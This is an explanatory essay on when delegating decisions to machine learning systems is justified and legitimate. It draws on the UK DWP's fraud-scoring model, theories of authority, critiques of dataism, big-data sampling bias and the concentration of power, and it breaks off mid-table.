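# Delegating decisions to machine learning systems: what could justify it and what makes it legitimate

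## What does it mean to give a machine learning system authority over a decision?

A machine learning system is software that derives a rule from past data and applies it to new cases. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, banks to set the terms of loans, employers to screen applicants, welfare offices to look for fraud, and armies to help find targets. Some writers now propose handing government to artificial intelligence. These are all cases of delegation, in which a person or institution entitled to decide lets someone or something else decide. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what could justify delegation and what would make it legitimate.

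Giving a machine learning system authority over a decision raises the question of who may decide, and by what right. This question concerns the relation between two parties. The decision-maker is the person, firm or agency that holds power through the system, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Much of the research on automated decisions concerns how accurate they are and whether they treat groups of people evenly, which does not settle the question.

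### A benefits office that scores requests for fraud

A simple example comes from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who apply for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Before paying, it runs requests through a model that it trained on the outcomes of earlier advances, according to its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

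The model produces a score estimating the probability that a request is fraudulent. The score is not a recommendation, because a 10 per cent chance of fraud is compatible with paying at once, asking for a document or refusing.

Somebody has to choose the score at which a claimant is flagged, because data alone cannot determine it. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the department flags claimants who score above this threshold, and staff review them. Suppose a review costs the office *c* and always catches a fraud that would have cost it *L*. An office that cared only about its own money would then review every request whose probability of fraud exceeded *c*/*L*. The average advance is about £570, so if a review cost £57, the threshold would be 10 per cent. The threshold rises if the office also counts the harm of a delay to someone with an empty bank account, and falls if it counts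 the deterrent value of checking. A person has to judge whose losses matter and how much. The DWP gives no figure for its threshold in the transparency record, where it also withholds the model's architecture and the details of its training data, citing an exemption in freedom of information law.

At the DWP, a high-scoring request then goes to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. Other offices use scores differently. In the local councils that the privacy campaigners Big Brother Watch describe, a low-risk claimant may only have to show copies of documents, while a high-risk one must show originals and may get follow-up calls or a home visit.

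The last element is the entitlement to act. The employee may refuse the advance because their office carries that power, and the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way. The model's performance provides neither the power nor the means of appeal. According to the DWP, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. Even if it were thirty times as effective, an outsider with a copy would have no right to refuse anyone an advance.

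### Degrees of delegation

The same score can carry very different weight, depending on what the office does with it.

| Degree | What happens when the score is high | Who must act to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An official considers the score along with other evidence and decides | No one; the official has yet to decide |
| Default with override | The office refuses unless an official steps in and justifies it | The official |
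| Binding decision with appeal | The office refuses and no official looks first | The claimant |
| Binding decision without appeal | The office refuses and the matter ends there | No one can |

An office can move down this table without changing its software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a system that recommends how to share out work. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations are the standing assignments, and an employee who wants to depart from one has to justify it. The bottom row is familiar from private life. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, give the example of a social media platform that throws a user off without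 explanation or any chance to appeal.

Real systems seldom fit in a single row, because one score can affect several decisions. The DWP's model has less influence over the refusal of an advance than an adviser would, since the employee never sees the score and does not know that a model generated the referral. The department also mixes in a control group of other requests. Staff refused about 7,000 of the requests that the model flagged over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5 million, according to figures from the department's top official in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years obtaining details of a DWP benefits-fraud algorithm with similar safeguards. It concedes in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that it could not prove the algorithm decides anything about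 a claim's status.

The score has much more control over a separate decision, which is whether a request gets reviewed at all. A high score sends the request to an employee. The appeals that the DWP mentions are against payment decisions, not selection for review. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares flagged requests with others that the department approves automatically, although the department also writes that there is "always a human intervention and decision". Staff decide the cases that the model or some other control picks out, and the rest are approved without review, so the model helps to ration staff attention. Few people will object to prompt payment, but for honest claimants whom the model flags, the median extra wait is one day.

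The wording of official assurances can depend on this difference. In October 2026, the department was asked how many claims its models had referred for investigation. It replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A month later it was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Both statements can be true because a review is not an investigation, but they give little information about how far the department now relies on a score to choose whom to check.

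### Three ways to automate, and who writes the rule

So far we have taken the rule as given. Barocas and colleagues ask where it comes from, and they find that the word "automation" is used for three quite different things.

An agency can automate its existing rules without machine learning. Programmers translate an eligibility policy, for example, into software, which has the advantage of applying it the same way every time. But programmers make mistakes, and where the policy is vague they fill the gap themselves, which amounts to making policy without a mandate. The software also can't take account of anything its designers failed to foresee. In one American system for allocating home care, a form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that an amputee had none.

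Where officials have relied on judgment rather than a written rule, an institution can train a model to imitate their past decisions. Automated essay grading works this way. A model might learn to reward sophisticated vocabulary, because good writers tend to use it, and so agree with most teachers' marks without checking whether an essay makes sense. Such a model can reproduce the graders' prejudices and also make mistakes that no grader would.

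The remaining kind is predictive optimization, which bases decisions on the rule, learned from data, that best predicts a chosen outcome. Decision-makers pick a target, a measurable outcome that stands in for their goal, though perhaps badly. A college might choose its students' later grades. An algorithm then works out which facts about past applicants predicted those grades and how much weight to give each, and the college admits the applicants who score highest. The machine has taken over writing the rule, even if clerks could apply it with pencil and paper.

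The DWP's model mostly fits this category. Its target comes from the recorded outcomes of past advances, and when the department checks the model, it counts a referral as correct if an employee went on to refuse payment. The model may therefore be partly predicting what DWP staff will call fraud, rather than fraud itself. Barocas and colleagues warn more generally that, without an objective record of the target, a model that appears to predict outcomes is partly an imitation of human judgment.

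Their account of predictive optimization also answers the common defence of machine decisions that people are black boxes too, and often more biased ones. This defence compares a model with one official, but institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's discretion. Because individuals are unreliable, institutions write rules, divide up roles, and add protections such as notice, reasons and a way to correct errors. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, says that institutions demand reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". A learned rule covers everyone who applies, as a regulation does, so the fair comparison is with the drafting of a regulation and the safeguards that normally accompany it.

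The two ways of drafting differ in what people get to argue about. A committee that writes an admissions policy debates the criteria and their weights, and can make room for need or desert. Once a college adopts predictive optimization, the weights come from the data and most of the debate is about which target to predict. This narrower debate is a loss, but having to name a target forces policymakers to say what the policy is for. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work the chapter describes, studied the rules American housing authorities use to allocate assistance. Without naming a target, the authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, and it was hard to tell why from their deliberations.

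People may call a decision arbitrary for two different reasons. One is that officials apply the rule inconsistently, which any kind of software helps with. The other is that nothing supports the rule, as when a coach consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Predictive optimization is the only kind of automation that addresses this second complaint at all, because it uses a criterion only to the extent that the criterion predicts something. Prediction may still not be a good enough reason to treat a person in a certain way.

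### Power, authority and the reason to believe

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) adopts a definition of power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. A mugger has power in this sense. Authority, by contrast, is a matter of standing, and the word has two senses that are easy to confuse when the authority is a computer.

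A weather forecaster is an authority on rain. The forecast gives people a reason to believe something, but it isn't an order they could disobey. A court has a different kind of authority, because its order gives people a reason to act, whatever they believe about the merits of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this practical authority and distinguishes three statuses within it: being justified in issuing and enforcing directives, being able to impose duties on people, and having a right to rule. According to what Dagger calls the standard account in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, people owe obedience to those who rule by right.

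If a fraud model has a good record, an official has some reason to believe that a request with a high score is suspect. Any duty the claimant has to put up with a refusal must come from something else, such as the law that set up the benefit. The official's duty to open the file comes from an employer's instructions, which would be just as binding if the model were poor. Yasseri and colleagues observe that staff may have to follow recommendations they distrust, or may trust a system's advice without accepting that it has any right to direct them.

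The phrase "algorithmic authority" first referred to the forecaster's kind of authority. The law blog post *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* records that the internet writer Clay Shirky put it into circulation in a 2009 post. Shirky meant the decision to treat as authoritative an unmanaged process that extracts value from many unreliable sources, without any person saying "Trust this because you trust me". His examples included Google's search ranking and, more loosely, Wikipedia. P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, which excerpts Shirky at length, describes how such authority grows in steps: the process gives good results, people come to trust it, and then they notice that others in their group trust it too. At that point, looking something up there counts as answering the question. Shirky thought most uses at the time were closer to settling a bar bet than to defending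 a dissertation.

The term "algorithmic authority" was used for systems that people chose to consult, but Metaviews (2016) notes that it has since spread to newsfeeds and other sorting that people undergo without asking for it. In its current, broader sense, a system has algorithmic authority if its output settles a decision or if people follow that output without weighing the matter afresh. This covers both a trusted search result and an automatic refusal, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

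The term "algocracy" has a separate origin in the study of work. The sociologist Aneesh (2002), in *Technologically Coded Authority*, sought to explain how firms were managing with fewer layers of middle managers. The abstract, which appears in P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, distinguishes governance by office, by surveillance and by code. Aneesh (2009), in *Global Labor*, applied the idea to people in India who worked online for American corporations with no supervisor on the same continent. The software they worked through governed their work, much as legal rules govern bureaucracies and prices govern markets. Such code constrains workers without giving them orders. If a form has no field for some fact, as in the home-care case, the worker has no way to enter it. Political writers later used the word for rule in which algorithms structure and limit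 human participation in public decisions.

### Legitimacy, and why fairness does not supply it

Power can be legitimate in a descriptive or a normative sense. It is descriptively legitimate if people believe it is rightful, whether or not it is. The German sociologist Max Weber built a theory of obedience on such beliefs. Power is normatively legitimate if its holder is in fact morally permitted to exercise it. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a moral judgment, which a poll showing public support would not refute.

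Stone and Mittelstadt argue that whether people accept a system's authority and whether that authority is justified are especially likely to differ when the system is automated, because people stop questioning what they use every day, figures look objective, and firms keep the workings secret. As examples of misplaced confidence, they cite three companies, Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They still see value in descriptive legitimacy, meaning public acceptance, since an institution that needs public support can be pushed into changing its conduct.

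The philosopher Seth Lazar evaluates power by asking who exercises it, how, and to what ends. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how power is exercised, while legitimacy concerns who exercises it. You might manage a spendthrift friend's money far better than your friend does, with care and with your friend's interests at heart, and still not be entitled to manage it. Conversely, a girl is entitled to choose her birthday dinner even if she ignores what her brother likes.

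The DWP's model shows that checking how a system makes decisions can displace the question of who should make them. In its 2025 fairness assessment, the department found that the model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals, although staff refused them no more often than UK nationals once flagged. It also found that the model flagged some age groups more often but less accurately, and it committed to retraining the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, then looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action after receiving assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. These checks were proper, but even if they had found no disparities, they would not have settled whether the department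 may sort applicants by predicted dishonesty or who should set the threshold.

Barocas and colleagues agree that legitimacy comes before fairness. They warn that critics often attack a system for bias because that argument is easier to win, and the firm then evens out its error rates and keeps using the system. Stone and Mittelstadt nonetheless accuse them of blurring the line. The complaint has some force, because the textbook chapter asks whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given setting, and much of its answer concerns whether the decisions rest on good reasons and relevant facts. That question is sensible, but it treats legitimacy in a broader sense, which comes close to assuming that deciding well can give someone the right to decide. The narrower sense has the advantage of leaving that open.

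### Who holds the power when a system decides

An algorithm can turn people down because somebody has arranged for its output to count as a refusal. For Stone and Mittelstadt, the decision-makers include the officials who use a system and the specialists and firms who design and deploy it, whose choices also affect decision subjects. One system can therefore have several decision-makers, and each needs a justification for its power.

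Their main example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for American courts from the company Northpointe. A judge has a public mandate to detain a defendant before trial. When courts began to consult COMPAS scores, Northpointe, which had no such mandate, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. The judge's power also changed, because the judge now drew on an assessment that was hard to inspect.

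The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI raises any new problem here, because governments use it inside systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion does not matter. They argue that a change in the parties or the kind of power creates a new relation, which needs its own warrant from consent, reasons that all could accept or democratic authorization. They accept that a lender with an established right to set loan terms may need no further warrant. The test is still demanding, because most models change how an office decides, and it takes judgment to say when a new method amounts to a new kind of power.

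The DWP falls between these cases. The advances model belongs to its own Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, and the department reports no third-party involvement. Before it had the model and its other data-driven checks, it required every claimant to attend an appointment where staff verified their circumstances face to face. Much of the power to decide who looks suspicious has since passed from those staff to analysts who never meet claimants, but it has stayed inside the department.

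If the department had bought the model, a supplier would have made some of those choices. British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector depends on a few large providers, among them Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. Renting servers from a company does not give it a share in deciding who gets a home visit, but a supplier comes closer to having one when it also designs the score and the office can neither inspect the design nor afford to leave.

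## Does the free flow of data advance knowledge, and would that justify obeying algorithms?

The Department for Work and Pensions may refuse an advance because the law allows it to, however well or badly its model detects fraud. Dataism is the view that the flow of information is the supreme value and that authority should instead go to whatever processes data best. If dataists are right, a good enough model has a claim to decide even without legal authority or anyone's consent.

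The view is that the free flow of data advances knowledge and that people should therefore obey algorithms. There is good evidence that people learn more when data flows freely, though less than enthusiasts suppose. Even perfect evidence of this would not show that anyone should obey an algorithm.

### Who holds the view

The columnist David Brooks introduced the word "data-ism" in the New York Times in February 2013. He called it the rising philosophy of the day and said it assumes that we should measure everything we can, that data reliably filters out emotion and ideology, and that data will help us foretell the future. Brooks was sceptical, but thought data did two things really well. The first was to correct mistaken intuitions. Most candidates, for example, believe that outspending an opponent wins elections, but political scientists who studied the 2004 American election found that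 running 1,000 more commercials than the opponent in a county gained a candidate only 0.19 per cent of the vote. The second was to reveal patterns nobody had noticed, for example that confident people say "I" less often than others. Brooks left open when people should follow the data and when they should trust their intuition.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari developed the label into a creed in his book *Homo Deus* (2016). In his account, dataists believe that the universe consists of data flows and that the worth of anything depends on what it contributes to processing data. They see organisms as algorithms, meaning procedures that turn information into behaviour, and societies as data-processing systems with individual people as their chips. A good dataist should therefore connect to more and more media and keep information moving. Harari has called the creed's first martyr Aaron Swartz,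 an American activist whom prosecutors charged over the bulk downloading of academic articles.

In the talk *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari says that with enough computing power and enough measurements of people's bodies, someone could build an algorithm that understood people much better than they understand themselves. Authority would then shift to the algorithm, and elections and free markets would become "as obsolete as rain dances and flint knives". In *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) argues that this shift has already happened in medicine, where the most important decisions depend less and less on how ill a patient feels. His example is the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test in 2013 that she carried a dangerous mutation.

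In the same essay, Harari compares dataism with older stories about who should be obeyed. Religious myths supported the authority of gods, humanist thinkers such as Rousseau made human feelings and free will the highest authority, and "high-tech gurus" are now telling a story that supports the authority of algorithms. This is a claim about descriptive legitimacy. If enough people believe the story, they will obey algorithms, whether or not they ought to.

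Harari describes dataism to warn about it, though readers sometimes take him for a believer. In Noema's interview *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he sees some very good things in the shift of authority to data "but also some big dangers", and he has elsewhere raised the possibility that organisms are not algorithms. Refuting dataism therefore does not refute Harari, so it helps to find people who assert at least some of it themselves.

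One is Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine Wired, who argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that very large data sets were making the scientific method obsolete. In his account, scientists had always needed a hypothesis about mechanisms before they could trust a correlation. Now they could let a large enough computer find patterns in the data, because "correlation is enough". He gave the example of Google, which ranked one page above another using the statistics of incoming links, without knowing why it was better. He also cited Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms, about which he could say almost nothing except that their sequences were new.

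Another is Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT. In *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland (2012) expected data about behaviour, such as phone locations and card purchases, to give us financial systems that don't collapse and health systems that work. But he wanted each person to have the final say over data about them, and preferred systems with no central point that a dictator could seize. He also did not share Anderson's confidence in correlation. Almost every relationship in a very large data set is statistically significant, so he concluded that researchers must test causes in the real world far more than before.

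Anderson defends knowledge without theory and Pentland defends sharing data with consent, but neither argues that people should obey an algorithm. The complete creed is Harari's reconstruction, though its parts have serious defenders. Of those parts, the sharing of data has the best case.

### What free flow can achieve

Many people can use the same information without using it up. If other people can access a data set, they can also use it to answer questions its collectors never considered. Pentland adds that personal data is worth more when people pool it. Phone records might reveal influenza spreading between people early enough to stop it, but while each company keeps its records to itself, nobody can use them to help or harm people.

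This was a hope in 2012, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to try something like it. From April 2020, a group at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Facebook to invite a random sample of the site's American users each day to answer questions about symptoms, and later about vaccination and many other topics. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the survey, report in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it had gathered more than 22 million responses in under a year and a half. The group published aggregate results every day, usually within three days of receiving the answers.

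The survey asked respondents whether they knew someone in their community who was ill. For much of the pandemic, the answers matched the pattern of confirmed cases more closely than several other indicators did, including some based on doctors' medical claims. Several teams used the survey in forecasts of cases and deaths that they submitted to a hub sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Other researchers used it for studies that were not part of the original plan, on loss of smell as a sign of infection and on the risks of in-person schooling.

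Little of this could have happened if Facebook or the university had kept the results private. It is a success for open data, but one in which people chose whether to answer and the public received totals rather than individual replies. That supports Pentland's position that people should be able to share their data and that institutions should make it easy. It doesn't support the idea that information should flow whether or not people agree, which would follow from treating its flow as the supreme value.

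### Does more data mean more knowledge?

The same survey is also a well-known example of how a huge data set can mislead. To see why, we need a result from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, whom an agency had asked whether to trust a survey of 5 per cent of a population or administrative records covering 80 per cent. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers the simplest kind of question, which is what the average of something is across a population. The difference between the average in the data and the true average is

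error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that the data covers. The standard deviation σ measures how much people differ in their answers. If everyone were the same, one answer would be enough. The correlation between whether a person is in the data and that person's answer is ρ. It is zero on average in a random sample, because chance decides who gets in. It moves away from zero when people with one answer are more likely to be recorded than people with another. The formula is exact for any sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

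Meng applied it to polling for the 2016 American presidential election. Suppose that 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, say whether they will vote for Donald Trump. Opinion is split nearly evenly, so σ is about 0.5. Meng estimated from a large election survey that ρ was about −0.005, which means that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Leaving aside the sign, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so the poll would understate Trump's support by about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*, which is also 2.5 points when *n* is 400, so the poll of 2.3 million people would be no more accurate than a poll of 400 people picked at random.

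The poll's size also hides the problem. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Anyone who treated the poll as a random sample would report a margin of error of about ±0.06 percentage points and be almost certain of a wrong figure.

A correlation of 0.005 is enough to do this when few people respond. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) restates the correlation as Trump voters being 0.001 less likely to answer. If only 1 per cent of people answer, that gap is a tenth of the response rate. About 950 of every 100,000 Trump supporters would reply, compared with 1,050 of every 100,000 other voters, so in an evenly split electorate Trump's share of the replies would be 47.5 per cent instead of 50. A bigger sample with the same gap would not remove this bias.

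The formula also gives the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as a given data set. For the American electorate, the results are roughly as follows.

| Share of voters in the data | Equivalent random sample if ρ = 0.005 | Equivalent random sample if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 3.9 million | 40,000 |

A random survey of 5 per cent of voters would include more than 11 million people and have a smaller error than any row of the table. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred the pot. The bottom of the table gives Dataists some support, since the error vanishes once the data covers everyone. This may be the best argument for recording everything. But the people missing from a nearly complete data set tend to be those who are hard to reach or who have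 refused, so completing it may mean recording people against their will.

The vaccination campaign of 2021 offered a rare chance to check surveys against an actual count, because the CDC was recording the doses people received. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys. The Carnegie Mellon and Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, and a Census Bureau survey had about 75,000 in each round. By May, these two surveys overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The third survey, by the polling firm Ipsos for the news site Axios, had about 1,000 respondents per round. Its error never went much above 4 points, and its stated margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook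 survey estimated vaccine uptake no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have.

Bradley and colleagues attribute part of the error to who answered. People with no education beyond high school were 39 per cent of American adults but only 21 per cent of the Facebook sample, even after its designers had adjusted it for age and gender. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and lent tablets to people without internet access. Adjusting the figures afterwards is a poor substitute for such careful recruitment, as the Census Bureau corrected for education and race and was still off by more than 10 percentage points. A small survey is not necessarily accurate either, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also got the figure wrong.

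Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect changes quickly and compare places, not to measure the level of vaccination. A steady bias does little harm to either purpose. By early May the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate much as the CDC did, with a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A random survey would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well in the summer. The ranking had been poor in March, when few people were eligible and the states hardly differed, which would have made the task hard for any survey.

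Later work largely supports them. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the American survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of about 15 people for the level of vaccination, but of about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. In India, where the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, the figures were 2 and about 1,900. Bradley and colleagues had objected that the American survey got the trend wrong too, but both findings can be true, because small errors in the same direction add up. The survey's typical error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, when vaccination was rising by about 3.5 points a week, and between February and May its overestimate grew from about 5 points to nearly 16.

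So the same data can be excellent for one question and almost worthless for another, and no one can judge its quality until someone has chosen the question. It also matters whether the question is about prediction or causation. Pentland imagines a data set in which people who drive to work on Mondays are more likely to catch flu. A pharmacy deciding how much medicine to stock could use that fact without explaining it, and for such purposes Anderson is right that correlation is enough. But a city thinking of banning cars on Mondays would need to know whether driving causes flu. Many decisions about people are like the city's, because the decision-maker plans to change something and wants to know what will happen as a result.

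### From knowing to deciding

Suppose these problems can be overcome, and an algorithm has good data about everyone and can identify causes as well as correlations. A dataist would then argue for obeying it as follows.

1. The more freely data flows, the more whatever processes it can know.
2. Some algorithm can process the data about people better than any person or institution can.
3. So that algorithm will know best what each available choice would lead to.
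4. So that algorithm should make the choice.

The trouble comes between steps 3 and 4. Knowing what each choice would lead to is not the same as knowing which result to prefer. The argument needs a further premise about ends, to the effect that the algorithm is pursuing the right goal. (It also needs a premise that whoever knows the best choice is entitled to impose it, which is a question about expertise that arises for human experts too.)

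Harari's own example shows that data alone doesn't settle a decision. Jolie's test gave her information about her risk of cancer, and she chose to have preventive surgery. Another woman with the same result might understand the data equally well and prefer regular screening, because she minds the operation more or the uncertainty less.

The gap is harder to see when an institution has already chosen the goal. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Social Science*, a review of Pentland's work, describes a study of a bank's call centre that produced tens of gigabytes of data. Changing the coffee-break schedule slightly so that team members could spend time together informally raised productivity by $15 million a year. The data could identify a better schedule because the bank already wanted productivity. If some employees had preferred to take their breaks alone, more data might have shown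 how strongly they felt, but not how much their wishes should count against the bank's.

A dataist could try to supply the missing premise by making the flow of data itself the goal, which is how Harari describes the creed. This has the unattractive consequence that a benefit claimant's hunger would matter only to the extent that it affected the processing of information. The goal is also hard to justify, because no quantity of data shows that data flow is the supreme value, and the usual reasons for wanting data to flow appeal to something else. Pentland wants people to share data in order to stop pandemics and to make the world greener and fairer. Those are good reasons, but they make the flow of information a means, which should not be pursued when it stops serving those ends.

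Humanists say that goals have to come from people. They hold that human feelings and choices give everything its value, so an algorithm can advise us on how to get what we want but has no authority to tell us what to want. Dataists reply that feelings are themselves the output of a biochemical algorithm, and that people relied on them because nothing better was available. Once an outside system can identify our wants more accurately than we can, they argue, it can supply the goals as well as the means, and humanists who care about what people want should welcome it.

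This reply is partly right, because people do misjudge what will make them happy, and records of their behaviour can reveal it. But it treats human wants as what matters, which is inconsistent with the claim that data flow is the supreme value. It also assumes that there is a single fact about what a person wants. Someone may spend three hours a night on a social media feed and sincerely wish to spend none. Pentland thinks that where we spend our time and what we buy determine who we really are, while our posts only tell people what we would like them to hear. On that view, the three hours count as what the person wants, despite the wish. Ranking the habit above the wish is a judgment about which should take priority, and even a complete record of both would not settle it.

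Whether organisms are algorithms matters less to the case for obeying machines than both sides tend to assume. Machines may predict people's choices very well even if organisms are not algorithms. And if they are, people are algorithms with plans and attachments of their own, and someone would still have to show why they should obey other algorithms.

Different people's wants also conflict. Even complete knowledge of those wants would not settle whose losses should count for more, and setting any threshold for checking benefit claims requires that judgment. A dataist could propose satisfying as many wants as possible, but this is a moral theory. Some people object to sacrificing a few claimants to satisfy more wants overall, and their objection does not come from a lack of information.

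Harari's comparison of elections with rain dances depends on a similar assumption. A rain dance is obsolete because it was supposed to bring rain and doesn't. Elections would be obsolete in the same way if they served only to find out what voters want, since a good enough model could do that more cheaply. But voters also use elections to give someone the power to govern and to take it away. Even with a perfect forecast of the 2016 result, Americans would still have had to vote before anyone could take office.

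## Does deciding by data concentrate power, and in whose hands?

Dataists expect everyone to gain when information flows freely. Their critics reply that data tends to end up in a few places, and that whoever holds it gains power over the people it describes. This could happen because companies watch people who cannot watch them back, because large collections of data and computers can do more than small ones, because governments merge records they once kept apart, or because a single model replaces many independent decision-makers. Researchers have measured the last of these best, and have found real but incomplete concentration.

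### Watching people who cannot watch back

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" for a business model in which companies record people's behaviour, use the records to predict what those people will do next, and sell the predictions. Her paper *Big Other* describes new markets for both predicting and modifying behaviour. Companies that sell predictions have a reason to modify behaviour, because a prediction is worth more if it comes true. If a café pays a map company for each customer who arrives, the map company profits from knowing who is likely to want coffee, and profits more if it can route them past the café.

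This power depends on unequal knowledge. The map company knows where its users go, but they don't know what it has inferred about them or who pays for its suggestions. Zuboff calls this "epistemic inequality" in a newspaper article. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) asks who knows, who decides who knows, and what power sustains their authority. Better predictions would not answer those questions. Zuboff writes in *New Labor Forum* that it is easy to imagine the digital world without surveillance capitalism, and she does not blame computers as such.

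Companies clearly know far more about their users than users know about them, but there is less evidence that they can steer people at will. Even heavy television advertising barely moved votes in the 2004 American election. Messages aimed at individuals may work better, but a company that can predict a person's choice can't necessarily change it.

For Seth Lazar, having power over people means being able to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires, even without controlling them completely. Computing systems give their owners this power because people now do so much of their working, socialising and shopping in them. The owner of a delivery app decides which jobs a driver sees and which customers can complain. The owner can also make an act impossible, whereas a state usually forbids it and punishes it later. Lazar thinks such power can be justified, but that its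 holders owe a justification to the people under it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and argues, on conceptual grounds, that some AI systems are centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises. Its examples include screening job applicants and approving loans, where a firm chose the system and can usually switch it off. In such cases, asking which firm holds the power is more informative. Describing AI systems as centres of power would fit better if people gradually lost the ability to take decisions back from them.

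### Why data and computing gather in a few places

A vendor spends about as much to build a screening model for one employer as for a hundred. If the model costs £1 million, a hundred employers can share it for £10,000 each, and few would pay to build their own. A product with more users also collects more records, which may improve it and attract more users.

The market for hiring software fits this pattern. Creel and Hellman (2022) observe in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that few companies or public agencies have the skills to build their own systems, and that over a third of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies, used the same vendor, HireVue. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 HireVue's customers included over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies.

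One reply is that extra data brings diminishing returns. With random samples, going from 1,000 records to 4,000 halves a firm's typical error, but halving it again takes 16,000, so a newcomer with a modest amount of good data may predict nearly as well as a much larger firm. If the data is biased, as in the vaccination surveys, more of it may not help at all. This limits the largest firm's lead in accuracy but not the number of people it can apply its predictions to, and a small lead may be enough to win most of the customers.

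### When governments merge their records

Governments can gain power from data they already have. In March 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which told federal agencies to give designated officials access to their unclassified records and to share data with one another. The following month, the tax authority agreed to help immigration officers locate people through tax records. The officers requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people that summer and received about 47,000. In November, a federal judge blocked the arrangement as probably unlawful.

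Governments have good reasons to combine records, such as catching fraud and sparing people from proving the same fact to several offices. But people give the tax authority their addresses so that they can pay tax. When another agency uses those addresses to find and deport them, the government gains a new power over them, even if every address is correct. Keeping the records separate limits what any one official can do.

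In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 article for the Atlantic, Harari argued that twentieth-century dictatorships were at a disadvantage to democracies because they tried to process all their information in one place. No central office could do this well, so countries that left decisions to many people and firms did better than the Soviet Union. Machine learning might remove this disadvantage, because models often improve with more data. A government that made all its citizens hand over their DNA and medical records would have a large advantage in medical research over countries that protect privacy.

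A lack of computing power was probably not dictatorships' only handicap. People who fear their government have reasons to give it false answers, and officials have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, so a dictator could hold records on everyone and still be badly misinformed. But finding opponents takes much less information than running an economy, so central data processing could make a dictator more secure without improving how the country is governed.

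### One model in place of many deciders

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects half of its applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, the first rejection guarantees the other nine, so the chance is 50 per cent. The table also covers cases where some employers share a model and the rest decide independently.

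| Employers sharing one model | Chance that all ten reject an applicant |
|---|---|
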